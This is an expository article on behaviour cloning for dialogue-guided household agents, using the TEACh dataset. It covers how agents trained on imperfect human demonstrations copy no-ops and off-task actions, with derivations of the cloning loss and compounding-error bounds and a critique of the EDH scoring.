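# Behaviour cloning from incorrect demonstrations and misaligned intent in dialogue-guided tasks

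## Learning to act from recorded conversations

Research on embodied dialogue studies simulated or robotic agents that discuss physical chores with people in ordinary language and carry them out. In a dialogue-conditioned task, the agent must act on a whole conversation, including questions, corrections and changes of mind, rather than on a single command. One common way to train such an agent starts with recordings of people. Researchers have two people talk through a chore while one of them does it, and they record what that person saw and did at each step. Each recorded sequence is called a demonstration. A neural network learns to predict the recorded actions, and in testing it takes that person's place.

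People demonstrating a task sometimes pick up objects they don't need, misread a message, or start on something their partner never mentioned, and the recordings include these mistakes. In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued that a network can learn these mistakes along with the skill. Their evidence came from the household dialogues in the *TEACh* dataset (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021). They proposed, as a first step, that the field avoid imitation learning, the family of methods that train an agent on examples of behaviour.

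### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest member of that family, and it treats acting as a prediction problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure as collecting expert demonstrations, choosing a network and a loss function, and fitting the network to the expert's actions, without modelling the reward the expert was pursuing. The fitted network is a policy, a function that assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. In ordinary supervised learning every training example comes with a correct answer, but behaviour cloning uses whatever the human did next as the answer, whether or not it was right.

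For a dialogue-conditioned task the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_t \mid x,\ o_{\le t},\ a_{<t}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $a_t$ is the action the human took at step $t$, $x$ is the dialogue, $o_{\le t}$ are the images up to that step, $a_{<t}$ are the earlier actions, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training looks for parameters that make the average small. If the policy gives the human's actual next action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the sum; at a probability of 0.1 it adds about 2.3. No term in the formula depends on whether the action helped.

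*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same loss but combines the images and past actions into a "history" and treats the dialogue as a "task condition". *Continuous Vision-Language-Action Co-Learning with Semantic-Physical Alignment for Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives it for a robot that follows a language instruction. When actions are continuous motor commands, researchers often replace the log-probability with the squared difference between the predicted and recorded commands, as in *HyperVLA* (2025). *HyperVLA* also notes that developers usually use behaviour cloning to train vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained vision and language networks that output robot actions. The 2022 argument is therefore relevant to current robots as well as to the small networks that prompted it.

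Researchers agree that the recordings matter. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) lists the quality and coverage of the demonstrations among the factors that shape a cloned policy's behaviour, and Gao and colleagues warn that demonstrations may contain errors and a mixture of operator styles. It is much less clear how much of a given fault in the recordings reaches the trained agent, and whether the agent's design changes the amount.

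### One request, two designs

In an example from Min and colleagues, one person asks for coffee in a clean mug and says the mugs are in the microwave. The other asks how many, and the first person answers one. To succeed, an agent has to find a mug in the microwave, wash it at the sink and run the coffee machine.

An end-to-end agent uses one trained network to map dialogue, images and past actions directly to the next low-level action, such as a turn or a grasp. The standard example on TEACh is the Episodic Transformer (E.T.), which Pashevich, Schmid and Sun built in 2021 for ALFRED, an earlier household benchmark. Padmakumar and colleagues adapted it by joining all the utterances into one text and supplying the past actions and images separately. At each step, the network outputs an action, such as Forward or Pickup, and the category of object to act on. A pretrained vision model then locates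 that object in the image. The simulator executes the action and returns a new image, and the cycle repeats. E.T. never has to produce anything equivalent to "the mug must be clean". If it goes to the sink, it does so because people in similar recordings did. The adaptation also drops the timing between talk and action, so the network has no direct record of which message preceded which movement.

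A modular agent splits the work among separate parts with explicit interfaces. In FILM, which Min and colleagues adapted to TEACh, a language component turns the conversation into a task type (here, coffee) and its arguments. A mapping component builds a map of the room from camera images, a search component proposes where to look for objects not yet on the map, and fixed rules convert the result into steps. In Symbiote, another modular system in their comparison, a language model writes subgoals, each an action and an object. For the coffee request, the list might begin "navigate microwave", "pickup mug", "navigate sink". Symbiote's other parts handle mapping, exploration and movement.

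E.T. uses every step of the human demonstrations as a training target. Symbiote uses the same demonstrations only to supply subgoals for its language component, so a person turning idly on the spot contributes nothing to its training. A needless grasp can still enter the training data, because "pickup knife" is a well-formed subgoal. A modular agent like Symbiote should therefore inherit fewer faults than an end-to-end one like E.T., but its design gives no reason to expect none.

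### The TEACh sessions

Padmakumar and colleagues hired crowd workers, gave each a tutorial, and paired them over a web interface to a simulated home. One worker, the Commander, could see the task, the remaining steps and a map of the room, and could search for the location of any object. The other, the Follower, saw none of the task information but was the only one who could handle objects. The Follower had eight actions for moving and looking, and eight for handling objects, such as Open, Slice and Pour. The pair could communicate only by text chat. The instructions asked the Follower to pretend to be a robot and the Commander to give one step at a time, but the interface did not enforce this or make them take turns, so their messages often crossed.

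The twelve kinds of chore ranged from watering a plant, which took Followers about 52 actions on average, to preparing breakfast, which took about 295. The workers produced 4,365 sessions, of which 3,320, about three quarters, succeeded. The team then discarded the successful sessions that would not replay properly in the simulator, leaving 3,047 usable sessions.

Keeping only successful sessions filtered out some bad demonstrations but not all, because success was judged by the state of the home. A coffee session succeeded if the room contained a clean mug filled with coffee, even if the Follower had made dozens of pointless movements. Commanders were not always helpful either. In one session the Commander sent the Follower to the wrong place for a mug, and in another the Commander kept changing the destination of some tissue boxes. ALFRED had fewer of these problems because a planning program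 generated its demonstrations and people only described them afterwards. Padmakumar and colleagues wrote that standard training, their own included, "does not account for such imperfections", and that a robust agent would need to learn which information is essential and which is irrelevant or wrong.

Researchers still use the TEACh dataset. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025) tests its agents on whole TEACh chores, and *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) draws new test scenarios from the dataset.

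### Two tests and their scores

TEACh has two tests for an agent in the Follower's role. In Execution from Dialogue History (EDH), the agent continues a partly finished session. It receives the conversation so far and the human's past actions and images, and must reproduce the changes the human then made before the next message. The released data contain 11,176 EDH instances. On average, the history contains 87 actions and the agent has about 20 left to produce, roughly five of which involve handling an object. In Trajectory from Dialogue (TfD), the agent starts from the beginning with the full text of the conversation and must complete the whole chore, which took the humans around 130 actions. Both tests have "seen" splits, set in rooms that also occur in the training data, and "unseen" splits, set in new rooms.

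Let $F$ be the set of required conditions and $E$ the set that holds when the agent stops. An episode counts as a success only if $F \subseteq E$, and the success rate is the share of episodes that pass. Goal-condition success gives partial credit:

$$\text{GC} = \frac{|F \cap E|}{|F|}$$

averaged over episodes. An agent that meets three of four conditions scores 0 on the first measure and 0.75 on the second. A further variant multiplies either score by the length of the human's action sequence divided by the longer of the human's and the agent's, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human keeps half its score. A human who dawdled sets a lenient standard.

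In EDH, $F$ comes from the human's behaviour, so an agent that sensibly switches off the coffee machine can fail because the person in the recording left it on. The dataset's developers later filtered the EDH instances to count only changes that contribute to the task, but Min and colleagues still found many faulty demonstrations after the filter. The filter applies only to scoring, so the training data keep every action. Padmakumar and colleagues describe the TfD check as comparing the agent's result with the changes between the start and end of the human session, whereas Min and colleagues describe its conditions as independent of the demonstration, so that any correct slicing of a tomato counts. On either account, an object that the human picked up and put straight back should not affect the TfD score.

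### The knife and the tomato

Min and colleagues use two recordings to illustrate the problem. In the first, the Follower picks up a knife, looks up and down, and puts the knife down again. Nothing in the dialogue calls for these actions, and they don't help reach the goal. A sequence like this, which returns the world to its earlier state, is called a no-op.

The other recording covers three stretches of a session. In the first two, the Commander asks for a slice of tomato and says where the knife is, while the Follower does something else. In the third, the Follower suddenly types "knife?" and then performs a long series of actions that the conversation implies but never states. This is misaligned intent ("unaligned" in the 2022 paper), in which the demonstrator is trying to do something other than what the Commander is asking for. Each action may look competent, and the fault shows only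 when the actions are compared with the conversation, so it is hard to detect automatically. A short program can detect no-ops by scanning for opposite actions in succession, but Min and colleagues had to count the misaligned demonstrations by hand. They found both faults in a substantial minority of the recordings.

Some of this behaviour may not be error. A person who looks around with a knife in hand might be searching for the tomato. Min and colleagues allow that such movements could in principle gather information, though they doubt it when someone repeatedly picks up and puts down the same object. Departures from the dialogue can also be helpful. In one salad session that Padmakumar and colleagues describe, the Follower slices the tomato and lettuce before the Commander asks. This serves the task, and most people would be glad of a robot that did the same. A demonstration is incorrect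 if it contains actions that do not serve the task or that harm it. A mismatch with the latest message is evidence of such actions, but sometimes weak evidence.

### The claim and what would test it

Min and colleagues argue from cases like these that end-to-end agents trained by behaviour cloning reproduce the demonstrators' faults in new situations without the intentions behind them. They say modular agents reproduce fewer of these faults because they work from more abstract descriptions of the task. In their comparison, E.T. repeated no-ops far more often than Symbiote did, and FILM never repeated them.

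*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the first part. It proves that, under idealised conditions, the policy with the lowest cloning loss has exactly the demonstrators' distribution of actions, which would include their mistakes. Real networks have limited data and fit it imperfectly, so the proof doesn't show how often a trained agent will pick up the knife. Finding that out requires counting the faults in the recordings and in the agents' behaviour.

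The comparison of designs is harder to interpret because E.T. and FILM differ in their maps, vision components and hand-written rules as well as in how they use the demonstrations. A gap between them therefore need not come from cloning. Experiments that hold the agent fixed and degrade only the demonstrations, or pair correct recordings with the wrong instructions, come closer to isolating the cause. Tests with live users and physical robots help show how serious the copied faults are, since a copied no-op may delay a person by a few seconds or ruin the chore. Attempted remedies also provide evidence about the cause. If changing only the training objective removes the copied faults from an end-to-end agent, its use of a single network was not the main cause.

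## Why copying actions also copies mistakes

Suppose 100 people reach the same point in the coffee chore, each holding a mug, after the same conversation, images and actions. Seventy-five carry the mug to the sink, and the other 25 needlessly put it down and pick it up again. These figures are invented, and they treat the mistake as one choice although it takes two actions in the simulator. A network trained on the recordings has to give this mistake some probability, which the cloning loss determines.

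### The policy with the lowest loss

Let $h$ stand for everything the network receives at one step: the dialogue, the images so far and the earlier actions. Let $\pi_D(a \mid h)$ be the share of demonstrators who take action $a$ after $h$. With unlimited recordings, the average cloning loss of a policy $\pi$ at $h$ is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_a \pi_D(a \mid h)\log \pi(a \mid h) \;=\; H\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid h)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

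The term $H$ is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, a measure of how much they vary, and no change to $\pi$ affects it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \pi_D(a \mid h)\log\frac{\pi_D(a \mid h)}{\pi(a \mid h)}$$

This sum is never negative, because $\log u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$. Equality holds only at $u = 1$, so the sum is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi_D$ agree on every action. The policy with the lowest loss is therefore $\pi_D$ itself, including its mistakes.

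In the mug example, a policy that gives the slip a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of about 0.56. A more sensible policy that gives it 0.05 has a loss of about 0.79, and one that gives it zero probability has an infinite loss, because the slip appears in a quarter of the recordings. So if a network learned to slip less often than people do, further training would push its slip rate back up to the human rate.

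The result holds only with unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent the demonstrators' distribution, and an optimiser that finds the minimum. It also covers only the histories that occur in the recordings, because the loss does not constrain the policy on any others.

### Two parts of the shortfall

Let $V(\pi)$ be the average score of a policy on whatever measure matters, with higher values better. Let $\pi^*$ be an ideal policy for the task and $\hat\pi$ the trained clone. Then

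$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_D)\big] + \big[V(\pi_D) - V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gap between ideal behaviour and the demonstrators, and the second is the gap between the demonstrators and their clone. The first does not depend on the clone, so more data from the same kind of people cannot change it. Suppose the ideal score is 100, the demonstrators average 80 and a clone trained on a small dataset scores 50. Of the clone's 50-point shortfall, 20 points come from the demonstrators and 30 from imperfect copying. Ten times as much data might raise the clone's score to 75, which would cut the copying part to 5 points but leave the demonstrators' 20 unchanged.

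How much of a clone's shortfall comes from its demonstrators depends on the measure. TEACh includes only successful sessions, so its demonstrators have almost no shortfall in success rate. An exact copy of their behaviour, wasted actions included, would also finish nearly every chore if the rooms responded to it as they did to the people. The demonstrators' shortfall is much larger when measured by the number of wasted actions. If an end-to-end agent such as E.T. often fails the whole chore, faithful copying of harmless slips can't fully explain its score, and something must also have gone wrong between the demonstrators and the clone.

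Under some conditions, the second bracket is negative, which means the clone does better than the people it learned from.

### Small errors over a long task

A clone's actions determine what it sees next, whereas in ordinary supervised learning one wrong answer has no effect on the next question. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can compound for this reason, and gave a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

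Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Each step of a task carries a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total over $T$ steps. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator visits. Then

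$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_D) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square comes from two factors of $T$. The chance that the clone departs at all from what the demonstrator would have done is at most $T\epsilon$. After its first departure, the clone may be in a situation that no recording covers, where it could incur the full cost at each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$.

For a task of 130 steps, about the length of a TEACh chore, the bound allows up to 16.9 units of extra penalty, out of a possible 130, if the error rate is one in a thousand. At one in a hundred, the bound is 169, which is more than the maximum possible penalty and therefore uninformative. The bound describes the worst case, but Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do reach quadratic growth. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training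 it always receives the correct previous item, but in testing it receives its own last answer. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 130 steps, their formula gives about 42 expected mistakes, compared with 1.3 if someone corrected the model after every step.

Mistakes in household chores are usually easier to recover from than that. Someone who takes a wrong turn in a kitchen can turn round. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. The bound then falls to $uT\epsilon$, which is 2.6 units over 130 steps if $u = 2$ and the error rate is 1 per cent. In this bound, however, $\epsilon$ must be the error rate in the situations that the clone itself reaches, where plain behaviour cloning collects no data. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects this data by letting the current policy act and asking the expert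 what they would have done in each situation it reached. It then adds those answers to the dataset, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

Both bounds compare the clone with the demonstrator, whom the original papers call the expert, so they concern only the second bracketed term of the shortfall. DAgger can teach a policy to recover from a wrong turn, but an expert who fiddles with mugs will also give fiddling as the action to copy in the new situations.

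These bounds are also hard to apply to TEACh because they count disagreements with the expert. That makes sense when the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, but people vary. In the mug example, a clone that exactly matched the demonstrators' distribution of actions would disagree with a randomly chosen demonstrator 37.5 per cent of the time ($2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$). The bound would then allow a very large loss, even though the clone scores the same as the demonstrators on average.

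Working with the log loss that cloning actually uses avoids this. Add up the divergence between demonstrators and clone over a whole episode:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \pi_D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

If the environment responds to the clone as it did to the demonstrators, $\Delta$ equals the divergence between their distributions over entire episodes. A standard inequality, Pinsker's, then limits how far apart the average scores can be. When the total score for an episode lies between 0 and $R$,

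$$\big|V(\pi_D) - V(\hat\pi)\big| \le R\sqrt{\Delta/2}$$

For success rate, $R$ is 1, so a $\Delta$ of 0.02 guarantees that the clone's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the demonstrators'. This guarantee does not depend separately on the length of the task. If the set of candidate policies is finite and includes the demonstrators' own, the gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes, and task length adds no further factor as long as the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

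This result is more hopeful than the quadratic bound, but the two are compatible. If the loss at each step can be as large as one, $R$ equals $T$. If the network makes separate errors at each step, $\Delta$ also grows with $T$. The newer bound can therefore still depend on task length through both $R$ and $\Delta$. It also assumes that some setting of the network reproduces the demonstrators exactly, which is a demanding assumption for a small network that has to read a conversation and recognise a kitchen. Neither result reduces the demonstrators' own faults.

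### Starting a slip and repeating it

The clone assigns a probability to each possible action. The rule for choosing an action from these probabilities affects which mistakes the clone makes.

One common option is to sample, choosing each action with its predicted probability. A perfect clone in the mug example then slips 25 per cent of the time. Given five independent chances during a chore, it slips at least once with probability $1 - 0.75^5$, or about 0.76. The other common option is always to take the most likely action. That clone never starts the slip, because the correct action has a probability of 75 per cent.

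Always taking the most likely action can fail badly as a way to avoid copying mistakes once a slip is already in the history. Suppose that 15 of the 25 people who put the mug down and picked it up then did it again, and that people who had done it twice were just as likely to do it again. Another slip is then the most likely action after each slip, so a policy that always takes the most likely action keeps repeating it forever. A policy that samples has a 40 per cent chance of moving on each time, so it usually stops fairly soon and repeats the slip ten or more times in only about 0.6 per cent of cases.

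Between these two rules lies low-temperature sampling, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. The lower the temperature $\tau$, the more the likeliest action dominates. In the example, a lower temperature makes the slip rarer at first and more persistent later:

| Rule for choosing | Chance of starting the slip | Chance of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
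| Sampling ($\tau = 1$) | 25% | 60% |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 10% | 69% |
| $\tau = 0.25$ | 1% | 84% |
| Likeliest action | 0% | 100% |

An agent's history can contain mistakes that the agent would never have started itself. In EDH, for example, the agent takes over from a human and inherits the human's history. In other settings, a failed grasp or a misread image might produce the same pattern. A no-op also restores the earlier view of the room, so the new image gives the agent little reason to act differently.

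Min and colleagues report this kind of behaviour in E.T., which tended to get stuck repeating the same no-op or unnecessary action ten or more times, sometimes until the episode ended. They did not test what caused the loops, so the explanation here is only plausible. If it is right, a mistake that delayed a person by two seconds can lead an agent trained on it to fail the whole task.

### Hidden intent

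The 15 people who repeated the slip came from a group that had already fiddled with the mug once, perhaps because they were bored or testing the controls, so they were not a random sample. A clone that slips by chance has no such reason, but its history now looks like theirs, so it continues as they did.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale with misaligned intent. Let $z$ be whatever drove the demonstrator's choices but is missing from the network's input, such as an intention or a piece of knowledge. The demonstrators' distribution is then an average over its possible values:

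$$\pi_D(a \mid h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h, z)$$

Take a second made-up example. The dialogue asks for coffee, but one Follower in four has decided to tidy the kitchen. Tidiers begin by picking up a plate 90 per cent of the time, and coffee makers do so 5 per cent of the time. Averaged over both groups, the clone picks up a plate with a probability of about 0.26. Once it has done so, the plate is in its history. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person with this history is a tidier is

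$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.05} \approx 0.86$$

so about 86 per cent of the weight in its next choice comes from people who were tidying. As a prediction about a person, that is correct. For the clone, one unlucky draw has turned into a long and quite competent episode of tidying that nobody asked for.

In this example, the hidden variable $z$ is whether the Follower means to tidy the kitchen. It affects what the Follower does, but not how the kitchen responds. A perfect clone that samples its actions therefore goes off task as often as the demonstrators did. This changes when $z$ also affects what happens next.

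Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work through the simplest such case. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the recordings don't include what the expert knew. The model correctly predicts that whichever box the expert picks contains the prize. When it has to choose for itself, it picks each box with probability one half and applies the same inference to its own pick, so it is certain of finding the prize but gets the frog half the time. The prize's location is a confounder, meaning that it causes both the action and the outcome in the recordings, but it has no influence on the model's own action.

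A clone makes an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion when it treats its own choices as though the informed expert had made them. They demonstrate it with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among five options with unknown pay-offs. The best option pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which option is best and picks it 60 per cent of the time, and picks each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the clone picks an option at random and gets nothing. It started with a probability of 0.2 that this option was the best, and the failure should reduce that to about 0.08. If the clone treats the choice as the expert's, the probability rises to about 0.33. In two of the three 20-round runs that Ortega and colleagues print for this clone, it settled mainly on a wrong option. Three runs are too few to measure how often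 this happens, but the rise in probability after a failure explains why a wrong choice tends to reinforce itself.

A forum post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, describes the same problem in terms of asking questions. If the demonstrator knows something that the model doesn't, the demonstrator will rarely ask about it, so a clone will rarely ask either and will have to act without the information. Sampling from the average over $z$ is mathematically the same as drawing a value of $z$ at random and acting as if it had been observed. In a household task, a Follower who noticed the mugs earlier might walk straight to the right cupboard. A clone whose input doesn't include that earlier view will walk to some cupboard with just as little hesitation, when it should have asked. The post also considers the reverse case, in which a model that knows more than the demonstrator gathers information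 it doesn't need, and argues that this is less dangerous and mostly wastes resources. The post claims that hallucination in the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 is an instance of the problem, but it gives no measurements.

The claim that more data closes the gap between demonstrators and clone assumes that the environment responds to the clone as it did to the people. A confounder breaks this assumption. The expert always finds the prize, but even a perfect clone finds it only half the time, however many recordings it learns from. Ortega and colleagues show that the remedy is to treat the agent's past actions as interventions, updating on their results but not on the fact that the agent chose them. To train a network to do this, they ask the expert what to do next after the agent's own actions, which resembles the DAgger procedure but serves a different purpose. A fixed set of recordings can't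 supply those answers. Once the agent departs from one recording, switching to another isn't safe because a different hidden cause may have produced it.

The delusion shrinks as the observations become more informative about $z$, and in TEACh the Commander often states both the task and where the objects are. The danger should be greatest where the dialogue is vague or where the Follower acted on information that the network never receives.

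### Causal confusion

A clone can fail even when its input contains everything it needs. A person picks up a mug because they want coffee and can see the mug, but in the recordings other things also coincide with that action, including whatever the person did just before. A network can achieve a low loss by relying on one of these coinciding events instead of the cause. De Haan and colleagues named this fault causal confusion in 2019.

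Someone crossing a kitchen presses Forward many times in a row, so the previous action predicts the next one well. If 80 per cent of recorded movements repeat the one before, always repeating the previous action predicts 80 per cent of them correctly without any information about the room. In testing, an agent that relied on this rule would start moving and keep going, whereas a person would stop on seeing the counter. E.T. takes past actions as a separate input, so it could use this shortcut, although that alone doesn't show that it does.

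Causal confusion and self-delusion can both leave an agent repeating itself, but they have different causes, and Ortega and colleagues explicitly distinguish self-delusion from confounding in the observations. The prize-or-frog clone has learned the right probabilities but misapplies them to its own actions, whereas a causally confused clone has learned the wrong rule because that rule fits the recordings almost as well as the right one. More recordings help with causal confusion only if the two rules predict different actions in some of them, for example when people stop abruptly. Thousands more recordings of people walking across open floors would leave both rules with nearly the same loss.

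Behaviour cloning also produces errors that no demonstrator made, so an agent that takes a pointless action may not have copied it from a person. To show that it did, researchers need to compare the agent's errors with those in its training data or, better, change the data and see whether the agent's errors change too.

### When a clone beats its demonstrators

On average, an exact clone that samples its actions without adjustment can at best match the people it learns from, but other ways of choosing actions can do better.

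In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to play chess from transcripts of human games. The model sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible and tested the claim experimentally.

A clone can make fewer mistakes than its demonstrators for the same reason that a majority vote can be more accurate than a single voter. Suppose a chore has 20 decision points, and each demonstrator independently has a 25 per cent chance of making a mistake at each one. Only about 3 demonstrators in 1,000 complete the chore without a mistake, but at each point about three quarters of all demonstrators choose correctly. A clone that always takes the most likely action therefore makes no mistakes, even if no demonstrator did the whole chore correctly.

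Taking the most likely action only helps if people's errors are spread across different actions. If 60 per cent of people leave the coffee machine on when they should switch it off, a clone that samples from their actions leaves it on 60 per cent of the time. A clone that takes the most likely action leaves it on every time, which is worse than the people it learned from. This method can also fail when there are several correct actions. If 20 per cent of people choose each of three good places to set down a mug and 40 per cent choose a bad one, the clone chooses the bad one even though most people chose well.

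Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who each generate data from their own area of knowledge. They described three ways a model can surpass its sources (skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization) and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help. This fits the voting account, since people with different habits are less likely to make the same mistake.

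Household dialogues are a harder case than chess. A chess position shows both players everything that matters on the board, whereas a Follower may act on knowledge that the recording leaves out. Chess players are also trying to win even when they make mistakes, while a Follower may be playing around instead of doing the task. The TEACh workers all used the same interface after the same tutorial, so some of their mistakes probably had a common source, such as a control that was easy to misuse. The vote also requires many examples of the same situation, but hardly any two sessions share the same long run of actions and the same conversation. The network therefore has to pool situations that it treats as similar, and the quality of the vote depends on how well it does that.

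Faulty demonstrations do not necessarily produce an equally faulty agent, because correct demonstrations can outvote them. With a fault rate of 25 per cent in the data, the clone could have a fault rate of zero or, once it gets caught in loops, one far above 25 per cent.

### What a subgoal interface removes

A modular agent that learns subgoals trains on the same recordings, but only after someone translates each one into the vocabulary of the interface. Two recordings with the same translation become the same training example, so if a demonstrator turns in a circle on the way to the microwave, the circle doesn't appear in the training data.

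The derivation at the level of actions applies again at the level of subgoals. The subgoal predictor with the lowest loss has the demonstrators' distribution over subgoals, including any errors that the vocabulary can express. If a quarter of the translated recordings contain "place mug" followed by "pickup mug", a perfect subgoal clone that samples will write those two steps a quarter of the time. To predict which faults can survive, one has to ask what each agent's interface is able to represent:

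| Fault in a recording | Low-level actions (E.T.) | Subgoals (Symbiote) | Task type and arguments (FILM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning in a circle | Can pass through | Removed | Removed |
| Putting a mug down and picking it up again | Can pass through | Can pass through | Removed |
| Picking up an object the task doesn't need | Can pass through | Can pass through | Can pass through, as a wrong argument |
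| Doing a different chore from the one requested | Can pass through | Can pass through | Can pass through, as a wrong task type |

Min and colleagues found that as the supervision became more abstract, the no-ops disappeared, "leaving only object choice errors". Wrong objects are hard to exclude with any such interface, because the agent must be able to name a saltshaker when someone wants one. Misaligned intent survives for the same reason. If a Follower tidies the kitchen instead of making coffee, the demonstration still yields an orderly list of subgoals, but they are paired with a conversation about making coffee.

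The table shows which faults an interface lets through, but an agent may still pick up a saltshaker for an unrelated reason, such as a vision component misclassifying it as a mug. Hand-written rules can also contain mistakes that no demonstrator made. FILM avoids no-ops only as long as its rules don't include any.

Subgoals also shorten the sequence that the learned component has to get right. If a chore of 130 actions becomes 12 subgoals, the factor $T^2$ in the compounding bound falls from 16,900 to 144. This somewhat overstates the modular agent's advantage, because choosing the next subgoal is harder than choosing the next movement, so $\epsilon$ may be larger, and the parts that carry out each subgoal can also fail. Even so, the shorter sequence alone might let a modular agent outperform an end-to-end one that has copied just as many human faults.

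The filter removes some useful movements along with the pointless ones. If a Follower turned in a circle to look for the mug, the translation discards both the search and the fidgeting, and the developers have to supply a search component to replace what was lost. An agent that tried to work out what the Follower was looking for could in principle keep the search and drop the fidgeting, but faulty behaviour is often consistent with several goals.

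## How often human demonstrations depart from the dialogue

Before testing any agent, Min and colleagues counted four kinds of fault in the TEACh recordings. They counted by EDH instance, a stretch of a session that ends when someone sends the next message. An instance containing a fault counted once for that fault, however many times the person repeated it.

| Fault | Training | Validation, seen rooms | Validation, unseen rooms |
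|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation no-op | 22.4% | 23.0% | 21.4% |
| Interaction no-op | 26.8% | 30.1% | 30.6% |
| Handling an unrelated object | 14.1% | 16.6% | 13.6% |
| Actions unaligned with the dialogue | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.4% |

The shares barely change from one part of the dataset to another, so a single bad batch of recordings can't explain them.

### How the counts work

The figures in the top three rows come from rules. For navigation no-ops, a program searched for four patterns: four turns on the spot, a step forward and back, a sidestep right and then left, and a turn right and then left. For interaction no-ops, it searched for consecutive opposite actions on the same object. Almost all of these consisted of putting an object down and picking it up again, which occurred in 25.1 per cent of training instances. Switching something off and on occurred in about 1.4 per cent, as did opening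 and closing something. An object counted as unrelated if it had nothing to do with the type of chore, as with a saltshaker in a coffee task.

The bottom row is the hand count. Min and colleagues don't report how many recordings they read or whether a second person checked the judgements. They seem to have used a sample. The seen-room validation set has 608 instances, and the other three shares in that column correspond to 140, 183 and 101 of them, but the hand count of 22.49 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number. If the training figure came from about 100 recordings, the true share could plausibly be between 17 and 34 per cent.

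The rules can also miss faults. The list of patterns includes putting an object down and then picking it up, but not the reverse. This omission is reasonable, since anyone who moves a mug picks it up and then puts it down, but the count may therefore leave out the recording in which the Follower picks up a knife, looks around and puts it back.

The four shares can't be added because one instance may contain several faults. Between 26.8 and 88.5 per cent of training instances contain at least one. The share affected also depends on whether instances or sessions are counted. The training set has 5,475 instances from 1,482 sessions, or about 3.7 per session. If interaction no-ops fell at random, about 68 per cent of sessions would contain one. The real figure is probably lower, because some people produce more no-ops than others.

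The same fault affects a much smaller share of actions than of demonstrations. If an instance has about 20 actions, five of which handle objects, and a quarter of instances contain an unnecessary put-down and pick-up, these extra actions make up about 2.5 per cent of all actions and 10 per cent of object-handling actions.

### The flaw in EDH scoring

Because EDH treats the person's changes as the correct answer, Min and colleagues looked for required changes that had no direct connection with the dialogue. In coffee tasks, 47.7 per cent of instances in seen rooms and 47.5 per cent in unseen rooms included an unnecessary change to the coffee machine's switch, such as leaving it on. Unnecessary changes to stoves or microwaves appeared in 35.6 and 28.3 per cent of tasks that might involve heating, and unnecessary changes to taps in 12.7 and 10.6 per cent of tasks that might need water. In about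 a quarter of all tasks, the person had picked something up and not put it down.

Altogether, 39.0 per cent of EDH tasks in seen rooms and 35.6 per cent in unseen rooms required at least one of these changes, even after the dataset's developers had filtered the conditions. An agent that did exactly what the dialogue called for could therefore pass at most 61.0 per cent of tasks in seen rooms and 64.4 per cent in unseen rooms. An agent that had learned to leave the coffee machine on would pass more, so the test favours agents that copy people's habits. This matters when researchers use it to compare a cloned agent with a modular one. Goal-condition success reduces the penalty because it gives partial credit.

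Some of these requirements probably reflect where an instance ends more than any mistake by the person. Suppose a Follower is carrying a mug to the sink and stops to ask a question. The message ends the instance, so "mug picked up" becomes part of the correct answer. An agent that has already put the mug in the sink may then fail, even though it is further along in the chore and can't know when the person paused to type.

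EDH can also overstate an agent's ability. Min and colleagues point out that some instances leave the agent almost nothing to decide, for example when only the final placement remains. In tests by Padmakumar and colleagues, an agent that chose its actions at random passed 1.3 per cent of validation tasks in unseen rooms. The tasks it passed were very short and involved handling a single large object. It passed none of the TfD tasks.

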